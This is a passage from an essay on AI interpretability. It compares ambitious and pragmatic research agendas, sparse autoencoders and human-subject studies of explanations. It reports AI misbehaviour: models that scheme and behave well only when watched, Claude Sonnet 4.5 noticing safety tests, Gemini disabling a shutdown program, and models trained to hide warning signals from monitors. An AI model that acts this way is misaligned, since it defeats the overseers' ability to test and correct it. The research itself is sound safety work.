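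By that reasoning, though, we would also have to reject much of science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount of gas n and a constant R. It assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, which is not true of any real molecules. But a student who learns from it that halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure understands gases better, and is very nearly right about ordinary air. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealisations, and some defend LIME as an idealised model of the network. LIME gives most words a weight of zero, which marks them as making no important difference and directs attention to the few that do. On this defence, an explanation can be wrong about the calculation and still give understanding, as long as it is right about which words mattered.

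But physicists know roughly where the gas law becomes inaccurate, and they have a better equation for those conditions. A person who reads a LIME explanation seldom knows how much the original text can change before the explanation stops being accurate. Other philosophers add that the false parts of an idealisation only make it convenient, and that any understanding it gives comes from the true parts. The faulty colouring program on the hospital ward would fail on either view, because it misrepresents which part of the film the output depended on, and that is what the doctor wants to know. Sullivan aims to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations without requiring either to be strictly true.

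Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for something closer to strict truth. They reserve the name "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations built from things actually in the network, and contrast these with idealised explanations that may offer only useful rules of thumb. How much this matters depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether a model recognises when it is being tested needs to understand the network's intermediate steps, but a loan applicant can learn which facts about her affected the decision without them.

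### The feeling of understanding

People are poor judges of whether they understand something. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, explain step by step how the devices worked, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because people noticed gaps in their understanding when they tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities. They suspected that people mistake what they can see in a device for something they know about it. A coloured patch on an X-ray could easily lead people to make the same mistake about a model.

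In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) extend the worry to researchers. They warn that scientists who rely on AI tools may overestimate how well they understand the world, and may take the questions their tools can answer for all the questions worth asking. Interpretability researchers can make a version of the second mistake. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, using a sparse autoencoder commits them to the theory that features are rarely active and combine by addition. If they forget this, they could mistake a long list of named features for a complete inventory of the network.

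Asking people to predict a model's output is a better test of their understanding than asking them how well they understand the model. Some participants study examples of the model's outputs with explanations, and others study the same examples without them. The experimenters then take the explanations away, present new inputs and ask both groups what the model will do. If the group that saw explanations predicts better, its members learned something about the model from them. Researchers call a model simulatable when people can predict its outputs in this way, which is a looser sense of the term than Lipton's.

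The choice of inputs determines what the test can detect. In the invented X-ray case, the model relies on the mark left by the portable machine. One doctor believes the model examines the lung, and another knows about the mark.

| Film | Prediction by the doctor who believes in the lung | Prediction by the doctor who knows about the mark | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased lung, mark present | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
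| Healthy lung, no mark | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| Diseased lung, mark removed | Pneumonia | Healthy | Healthy |
| Healthy lung, mark added | Healthy | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |

Both doctors do perfectly on the unaltered films, and only the altered ones reveal the mistake. A test on ordinary inputs can overstate people's understanding of a model in another way. If a model is right on 80% of cases, an expert who knows all the right answers can predict its outputs 80% of the time by assuming it is always right.

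Even a well-chosen test is imperfect evidence of understanding. A second neural network could learn to imitate the first and predict its outputs without anyone understanding either. A researcher might also know exactly how a mechanism works but fail the test because she can't do the sums in her head. And the test can only include alterations the experimenters have thought of.

### What behaviour may not reveal

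A language model that passes every safety test may be honest, or it may be scheming, meaning that it has aims its developers would reject and behaves well only while it expects them to be watching. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that knowing a model's mechanisms can make it much easier to tell such hypotheses apart when its behaviour doesn't help.

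An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. An honest model would pass the tests, and so would a schemer that recognised them, so the chance stays at 10% however many tests the model passes. Now suppose researchers can search the network for a mechanism that detects tests and adjusts the model's plans, and the search is positive for 80% of schemers and 5% of honest models. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the chance of scheming to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 64%. A negative result lowers it to about 2%. The developer learns something either way, provided the error rates are right. Measuring those rates is hard because researchers need models they already know to be schemers.

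Gao compares this kind of knowledge to a debugger. A programmer without one adds lines to a faulty program to print a few values, reruns it and tries to guess the fault from them. A debugger lets her pause the program and inspect its variables. Programmers who start using one, Gao writes, suddenly notice many false assumptions they hadn't realised they were making. Behavioural tests are like the printed values, since each reveals little and together they can mislead.

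In one respect, the comparison with a debugger overstates what interpretability offers. A debugger shows variables with names that a programmer chose, but a network's numbers have no such names. Researchers need an equivalent, and plausible but wrong names could mislead them more than a few printed values would.

Gao's other main argument is that future models will probably differ a great deal from today's, and developers who know why a method of aligning a model with their intentions works have a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes software by changing settings until the fault disappears and has no idea when it will return. This is an argument for general knowledge about how networks and training methods work, since a detailed map of one model might be of little use for its successor.

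Amodei makes a broader safety case. He writes that developers grow a model more than they build it, and because they cannot see how it works, they struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Looking for deception by talking to a model is, he says, a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, which may turn something up but is unreliable. Not knowing how models work also makes it hard to prove that a danger exists. In April 2025 Amodei knew of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, only experiments in somewhat artificial ones, and he sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with people who did not. Evidence from inside models might settle some of that dispute. He also hoped it would let developers systematically block jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, instead of discovering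 them one by one.

Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training and scan it again, as doctors use MRI to follow a disease. At the time, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. This aim is less demanding than Gao's, because developers could find a problem without knowing how the model works, as a radiologist can spot a tumour without knowing how the brain works.

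The cycle of scanning and treatment helps only if the treatment removes the fault and doesn't just teach the model to produce a clean scan. A commenter under Gao's post argues that any method that trains against a warning signal rewards the model for hiding it. Researchers who understood where the signal came from could correct the problem at its source, and the commenter thinks their methods might also be harder to evade.

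### Whether understanding is only a means

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability gets more attention than it deserves. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises her case. People who call for interpretable AI rarely make clear whether they want to understand the output, the inner workings or the justification for the output. These are different things, because the causes of an output are not reasons for it. Someone who asks a person why she gave an answer does not want to hear how her neurons fired. Krishnan's main point is that people want interpretability for the sake of other things, such as fairness and reliability, and there may be other ways to get those. A hospital that suspects its X-ray model of bias can compare error rates between groups of patients without examining the model's inner workings.

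*EIS II*, an essay on interpretability for AI safety, criticises researchers who value mechanistic insight above other tools. It argues that any insight is worth using if it helps people learn or do what they want with a model, and that defining interpretability to favour one kind of insight is arbitrary and limits what researchers can achieve.

Krishnan is right to distinguish causes from reasons. An applicant could not learn from a complete diagram of a loan model's circuits whether the bank had treated her fairly. But the reasons the bank gives her are worth little unless the decision was based on them, so, as Beisbart and Räz point out, explaining the reasons requires some explanation of how the decision was made.

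They also offer two replies to the claim that understanding is only a means. The first is that it may have value in itself, as it does elsewhere in science, though they concede that this holds only for things worth studying. A spam filter is hardly worth studying for its own sake, but a network with abilities that no human knows how to program is a better candidate. The second is that understanding may be an all-purpose means, like money, which people want before they have decided what to buy. This reply is strongest where developers do not yet know which fault to look for, as with CLIP and its paper labels. It is much weaker for the hospital that wants equal error rates, because the hospital already knows what to measure. Krishnan, according to Pedeferri, does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

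### How much understanding would be enough

Gao describes the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work, and grants that this may be impossible. Another commenter under the post thinks it probably is. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about an AI system, it requires more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even if she could take as long as she liked and look up only the parts relevant to each question, she couldn't be certain of an answer without showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. That would again require all the detail.

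She could settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but has found it hard in practice. For instance, when researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate. The commenter also sees no reason to call such a modest aim "ambitious" when it could equally be called pragmatic interpretability, the rival approach that judges research by its practical results.

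The argument about hidden structure counts against certainty more than against understanding. Biologists understand much about the heart without tracking its molecules. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use such cases to argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Life scientists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the true one. Researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A person could then work with a simple account and add detail only when a question requires it. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a defence of the field, likewise treats a complete understanding down to the neurons as neither likely nor desirable.

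Scheming is a hard case for this reply. Developers want to know that there is no mechanism anywhere in a model for deceiving them, and a simple account might leave out the part that matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how precise an explanation must be depends on its use, and that guarantees about a critical system may need much more precision than monitoring or steering does. Some researchers guess that detecting deception might require explaining only a tiny fraction of a network, while a method that kept working through further training might require explaining nearly all of it.

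Gao thinks the field can measure progress without settling what full understanding is. One kind of test checks descriptions of features. A program predicts how active a feature should be from its description alone, and researchers substitute those predictions for the real activations to see whether the model performs as well as before. Another kind checks explanations of circuits by scrambling whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant, which should leave performance unchanged if the explanation is right. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest measures that Gao and others have devised, so researchers use weaker measures and try to work up to the stronger ones. Other researchers would define success as the ability to debug a model, which means tracing a fault to a mechanism, repairing it without causing damage elsewhere, and proving that the fault cannot recur on a stated set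 of inputs.

The commenter who calls full understanding unattainable still likes most of the research Gao favours, and agrees that much of it is more likely to carry over to very different future systems. The two may not disagree much about what to work on. The commenter objects to justifying the work by the benefits of full understanding, which the commenter considers probably impossible.

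## The case for judging interpretability by what it achieves

Some researchers who used to share Gao's aim now take a rival approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, explains that the company's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because progress on such ambitious work, including its own, had been disappointing. The team now asks whether research helps with a problem that matters for safety, and it will use any method that does, including methods that don't involve looking inside the model. On this view, trust and understanding matter only as far as they help solve such problems.

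### Goals and stand-ins

The team wants the world to be ready for AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Since nobody can experiment on models that don't exist yet, the researchers work with today's models. They first choose a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. Then they look for a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that stands in for that goal. For this goal, the task might be to remove the difference in behaviour from a current model that behaves better when it notices a test. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

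They try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop new ones only when these fail. In one investigation, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when the prompt asked it not to resist. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added a statement that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied, so they had explained the behaviour without examining the model's activations. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain the behaviour of every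 model.

The team states two premises: its main priority is that AGI goes well, and it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It thinks either premise supports some of the approach. But the argument also depends on claims that are easier to dispute. One is that research advances faster with frequent feedback. A commenter under the post objects that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for using them, and that Newton and Darwin could not have supplied one. Another claim is that the first dangerous systems will resemble today's language models closely enough for methods to carry over, which Gao doubts.

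The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and it wants part of the field to continue doing it. But it believes most people in the field already prefer to follow their curiosity, so the next researcher to choose a project would do more good on proxy tasks. That depends on how researchers now divide their time, which the team admits it finds hard to judge.

### A perfect score

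The team's main example is a safety test that a model passed suspiciously well. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented situations in which it could benefit itself by doing something wrong. In one, the model was a company's assistant that had been leaking trade techniques to students. A compliance scan was about to expose this, but the model had a chance to delete the files without a record during a maintenance window. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report Anthropic released with the model, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the situations and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But in more than 80% of the situations, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation looked like a test.

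Anthropic's researchers wanted to know what the model would do if it didn't think so. They used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. To find a direction to steer in, they gave the model two short prompts, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and recorded its activations at the end of each. If *a*(fictional) and *a*(real) are the two lists of numbers, the direction is their difference:

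*v* = *a*(fictional) − *a*(real)

The researchers then ran the tests again, replacing the activations *x* at every position in the text with *x* − *cv*, where *c* sets the strength. This has no effect when *c* is too small and makes the model write nonsense when *c* is too large. They tried four directions made from pairs of prompts and ten sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content".

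| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, before steering | Misbehaviour before steering | Misbehaviour after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing for its own benefit (100 situations) | over 80% | 0% | from 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 situations) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind's post gives the result as roughly 8%, which matches the system card but is the worst result from 14 directions on one set of tests. Most directions produced misbehavior at a rate between 1% and 5%, or none at all. Even the worst rate was below Sonnet 4's 11%, and Sonnet 4 also misbehaved in over 40% of the sabotage situations. Much of the new model's improvement therefore seems to have been real. The post also describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the tests. Anthropic found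 no evidence of this strategic deception, though it could not rule it out. Anthropic suspects that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. After steering, the most common failure was going along with harmful instructions, and there was little sign of the model pursuing its own aims.

The case is still a serious problem for anyone who trusts a model on test results alone. By the 3/*n* rule, no failures in 100 independent cases would put the failure rate below about 3%, but only if the model behaves in later cases as it did in the tests. If it behaves better whenever it notices a test, thousands more tests of the same kind would only make the developers more confident in a wrong estimate. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the evaluation was not trustworthy, because a model could pass it without being able to keep the contract. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research,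 an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5 for deception, could not rule out that the model's low rates were due to it noticing the tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of similar tests on a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations, according to a passage Willison quotes from that model's system card.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes the two kinds of evidence as complementary, since evaluations draw out behaviour and interpretability examines what causes it. The steering experiment fits that description because it used the model's internals to test the evaluation.

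### How little they needed to know

The researchers changed the model's behaviour using only two sentences and a subtraction. They did not know how the network recognised a test or how that recognition affected its later choices, and the system card says they did not yet understand the mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the case to illustrate the pragmatic approach because the intervention produced a change that mattered for safety without requiring a full explanation.

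Interpreting the change took more work. Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also steered with ten randomly chosen features, which produced no misbehaviour. It was harder to rule out that the direction for "this is fictional" also contained something like "behave ethically". Subtracting it would then have created bad conduct in a model that would not otherwise have shown it. Anthropic could not exclude this, but thought it unlikely because the paired prompts mentioned nothing good or bad and the features did not appear to represent ethics. This reasoning depends on what the directions represent, so the researchers needed some understanding to interpret their result, even if they needed very little to produce it.

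Sparse autoencoders also contributed to the work. Anthropic used one to compare an early version of the model with the final one, and found that features for fake and fictional content had become more active on these tests during training. In a separate set of longer, automated audits, two directions stood out because they increased several kinds of bad conduct, and one of them was a sparse autoencoder feature. Google DeepMind's team, however, emphasizes how well the simple direction did compared with sparse autoencoders, which researchers had worked on for years.

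### The verdict on sparse autoencoders

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to translate any activation into a readable form. Researchers scored each new design on how closely its features could rebuild the original activations and how few features it used. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful, or what they would be useful for. The team thinks it learned little from the first six months of this work.

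In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing sparse autoencoders on detecting prompts in which a user wants help to cause harm, a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because they thought a detector that used only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

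They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The new prompts included jailbreaks absent from training and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capitals. The competing detector was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts.

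No single sparse autoencoder feature could properly separate even the training prompts. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on new prompts, the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder's reconstructed activations also lacked some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on them scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new ones.

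Other tests gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple alternatives could match sparse autoencoders even on tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

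The method did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before the comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe, which performed best. In other work the team supervised, researchers studying why models make things up came across features that were active when a model recognised a name. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar people or decline easy questions about familiar ones.

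In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) distinguishes two uses of sparse autoencoders. They are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but probes and steering work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The team Nanda leads stopped prioritizing research on sparse autoencoders because their usefulness did not justify the effort, though it did not call them useless.

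The harmful-prompt result may be weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than the scores suggest. Smith and colleagues admitted afterwards that they were no longer sure even a perfect one should have won. "Harmful intent" might not reduce to a few simple concepts. If so, the experiment showed that their prediction was wrong, but not that the method is inaccurate. They said that this result alone would not have changed their plans, and that the shortage of clear successes elsewhere persuaded them. A linear probe also needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. Developers have plenty of harmful prompts, but they may have no examples of a new model scheming, so a tool for finding the unexpected would be more useful there.

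### One layer of defence

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) responded in a personal capacity to Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability. He grants the usual argument that a deceptive model could imitate good behaviour perfectly but could less easily fake its internal processing. He once concluded from this that interpretability was the way to reliable safeguards, but he now thinks that neither behavioural methods nor interpretability can meet the standard this argument sets. Interpretability tools leave part of a model's activations unexplained, and a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception can hardly prove that she did not miss one.

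Nanda tentatively defines a highly reliable safeguard as one with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Without a breakthrough, he expects neither interpretability nor behavioural methods to reach that level against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He is unsure how far to trust this forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find a breakthrough. When a reader commenting on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* cited a deception probe that was 95% to 99% accurate, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data from new generations of models.

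He recommends interpretability as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy". In the earlier example of a search for scheming, a negative result lowered the chance of scheming from 10% to about 2%. If developers add a second check with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, and it is also negative, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But if the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at about 2%.

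An imperfect probe is most valuable when it catches models that the other checks miss. For example, a behavioural test and a monitor that reads written reasoning might both miss a model that has learned to appear honest in everything it writes, but a probe might catch it. Nanda still would not make interpretability the top priority for early transformative systems, because he considers monitoring written reasoning the easier gain.

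### When the metric improves

A measure often stops being a good one once people aim at it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every model that lies strategically. The team advises researchers to keep asking how progress on their proxy task could fail to bring progress toward their ultimate goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

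Steering against test recognition shows how easily this could happen. One obvious proxy task is to stop the model from mentioning tests. Every direction that Anthropic tried reduced such remarks on the 100 situations, but only some changed how often the model misbehaved, so directions with very different effects would all have passed. Choosing whichever direction produced the most misbehaviour would be worse, because it would reward directions that create misbehaviour as well as those that uncover it. The team warns against optimising for the rate of misbehaviour.

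In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) offer a way to judge how widely a successful result applies. They distinguish three kinds of claim: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other under tested conditions, and that a particular case would have gone a certain way if something had been different. Each needs stronger evidence than the one before. Steering Sonnet 4.5 supported a claim of the second kind, by showing that changing certain activations changed the model's behaviour on certain prompts. Developers want a claim of the third kind, about what the model would have done in one of those situations if it had believed the situation was real. The experiment supports such a claim only if we assume that steering changed that belief and nothing else that mattered.

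The blogger Yogesh's broader complaint, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026), is that pragmatic researchers claim to judge their work both by whether they learned something real about the model and by whether a chosen metric improved, but end up using only the metric. Methods that use a model's internals require more resources than methods that ignore them, yet both are judged on the same metric. Research therefore survives if it does best on the metric, whether or not anyone learned anything from it. Yogesh's example is natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable text that may describe things the activations do not contain. Yogesh advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

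The team had already answered part of this by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as when researchers try to discover an objective that others have hidden in a model. Any prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong can also serve as a proxy task. In one project, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the model it was made from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered. The researchers guessed that the original model could already reconsider but was bad at judging when to. So they let the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

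Like the altered X-ray films, that test shows that a measurable task can demonstrate understanding. The team requires new tools to beat a method that uses fewer resources, but when a project's contribution is an insight, the team mainly asks for a prediction that comes true.

Yogesh's worry about which research survives is harder to dismiss. The team thinks that most useful contributions on today's models are methods, so the fate of many projects will depend on how they compare with simpler alternatives. It also wants to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks. An approach that needs ten years to beat a linear probe would look like a failure until then. The researchers who did the Sonnet 4.5 work provide some evidence for a looser rule, since they use objective tasks mainly as a final check and are wary of relying on them earlier. According to Google DeepMind's post, their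 experiment began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model to think it was in real use.

### Trust in a named commitment

Pragmatic research can produce warranted trust, but mostly in narrow contracts. The linear probe can be trusted to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, for one model and several kinds of unfamiliar prompt. This trust is extrinsic and has the usual limits of trust based on a track record. A new model has different activations, so developers would have to train and test the probe again.

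For Sonnet 4.5, the relevant contract is that the model will behave as well in real use as it does in tests. The perfect score seemed to support trust in that contract, but steering gave developers a reason to trust it less. They could still reasonably believe that the model behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 on these tests, since this was true even when they steered it in the most damaging direction. Neither result warrants trust that the model has no hidden aims, because the researchers tested only the situations and directions they thought of.

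## Do explanations of predictions help people decide better

Ferrario and Loi called for experiments on whether explanations help physicians decide, and researchers have run dozens, in medicine and elsewhere. Usually, volunteers judge a series of cases with advice from a model built for one task, such as estimating prices or sorting reviews, and only some volunteers see explanations. The more informative studies report how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, in addition to how often their decisions are right.

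### The results that set the question

In many early experiments, the model was much more accurate than the volunteers. Explanations often improved the volunteers' decisions, but *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that a person and a model together never beat the model alone in those experiments. The volunteers might have improved just by accepting more of the model's answers.

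In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues made that less likely by choosing tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Well over a thousand crowdworkers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a written reason, which a human expert had sometimes supplied. People working with the model did better than either did alone, but adding explanations made little difference to their accuracy. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues reviewed this and similar work, and report that when a model was wrong, people did worse than they would have with no help.

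Clinicians did not do much better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with advice from a sound model, and others with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw coloured patches on the X-ray.

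| Advice | Diagnoses right without patches | Diagnoses right with patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The patches should have revealed the bias, because they covered parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians who saw them did about two points better than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance, and still did nine points worse than with no advice. The doctor whose model relies on a mark in the corner of the film is in a similar position. Even if the colouring program worked properly and highlighted the mark, she might well not react to it.

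Knowing how models work may not solve the problem either. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use common interpretability tools to look for faults in a model and its data, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or used them wrongly, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart as a sign that the model was sound. The data scientists were checking a model rather than deciding individual cases, but Ferrario and Loi's suggestion of finding faults before release would depend on people like them.

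The broadest summary is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall came from decision-making tasks. In the much smaller number of tasks in which people created something, such as a piece of writing, the combination tended to do better. The combination outperformed the better of the two when that was the person, and fell short when it was the AI.

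Including explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. The result for explanations is an average over many kinds, so some kinds may still help. Overall performance can also stay the same while people accept more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones, as Bansal and colleagues found.

### Newer experiments

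Experiments from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree, although their titles and abstracts sometimes overstate their findings. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants received advice from a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The model was right 98% of the time in ordinary tests, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until half the answers they showed were wrong. They also showed 102 of the participants explanations from SHAP, a feature attribution method.

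Over 12 tasks, participants switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one about 1.0 times on average, and from a wrong answer to the model's right one about 0.6 times, so taking the model's advice left them with roughly 0.4 fewer right answers each. Participants who found the model more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. Among people with similar attitudes, those who found the model more transparent made fewer such switches. The researchers conclude that transparency has two opposing effects, and that explanations can therefore backfire.

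But the experiment randomised only who saw explanations, and people's sense that a model is transparent could correlate with their other attitudes for many reasons. Seeing explanations had a correlation of 0.105 with switching to a wrong answer, and with 200 people, a correlation below about 0.14 could easily arise by chance. The experiment suggests a plausible way that explanations might mislead people, but it doesn't show that these explanations did.

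*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) looked at what happens when correct advice comes with a wrong explanation. The 160 online participants sorted photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. A language model wrote the advice and explanations, and the researchers made sure the advice was always correct. A wrong explanation pointed to things visible in the photograph but described them as features of another style. After 12 photographs with help, participants classified six more without it.

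| Help (40 people in each group) | Right with help | Right afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

All the advice in the experiment was correct, so the scores with help measure only how often people followed it. People followed it less often when the explanation was wrong than when it was correct. That lowered their scores here, but a habit of doubting badly explained advice would be useful with a system that makes mistakes. An experiment with only correct advice can't show whether people have that habit.

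The title refers to a "misinformation effect" that lasts after the help is removed, but the evidence for it is mixed. Afterwards, people who had seen wrong explanations scored nine points lower than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they scored about the same as people who had seen no explanations. However, their descriptions of the three styles were worse than the advice-only group's, scoring 54.6% against 62.4%. Wrong explanations can apparently leave people with a poorer understanding of the subject while hardly changing their decisions.

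### A net gain that does not add up

*AI Transparency Paradox*, an unfinished working paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports the largest of these newer experiments. In it, 257 Chinese medical students each worked through 15 diagnostic cases. For each case, a student divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw the AI's advice, and divided the points again. The score was the number of points on the correct diagnosis, and students earned more money for accurate answers. About half the students saw a short clinical explanation with the advice. ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model, produced the advice and the explanations, and its advice was right in 73.4% of cases.

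According to the abstract and introduction, explanations raised the score by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. The introduction also gives a net gain of 3.2, but weighting the two effects by how often the advice was right and wrong gives 0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6, or about 1.9. The 3.2 comes from a different pair of effects in the results.

| Where the figures appear | Effect when AI is right | Effect when AI is wrong | Weighted net effect |
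|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract and introduction | +4.3 | −4.6 | +1.9 |
| Differences between the groups' averages | +6.3 | −4.9 | +3.3 |
| Estimates in the appendix | +6.0 | −4.4 | +3.2 |

The two figures in the abstract probably come from an earlier analysis or a different measure. The draft has duplicated sections, one marked as old, and 4.3 appears in the results as the effect of explanations on something else. A net gain of a little over three points is better supported.

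That other measure is worth explaining, because it shows how much weight students gave the advice. Suppose a student puts 40 points on a diagnosis and the AI then recommends it. If she knows that the AI is right 73% of the time, and that its errors fall evenly on the other four options, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.4 × 0.73) / (0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.27/4) ≈ 0.88

If she moves to 95 points instead of 88, she is treating the AI as about 88% accurate. The researchers worked backwards in this way from every answer to the accuracy the student seemed to assume. Explanations raised that assumed accuracy from 83.9% to 88.2% when the advice was right (the 4.3-point rise), and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. Students already gave the advice too much weight, and explanations added nearly the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong.

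Wrong advice did the most damage to students who had started with the right diagnosis. They put about 80 points on that diagnosis before the advice, 36 after wrong advice without an explanation, and only 21 after wrong advice with one. The paper's introduction attributes the 14-point difference made by the explanation to students who were unsure of themselves, but the results report it for students who had started with the right diagnosis. When the AI was right, explanations helped students who had started with a wrong diagnosis by almost as much, raising the points they put on the right one from 75 to 88.

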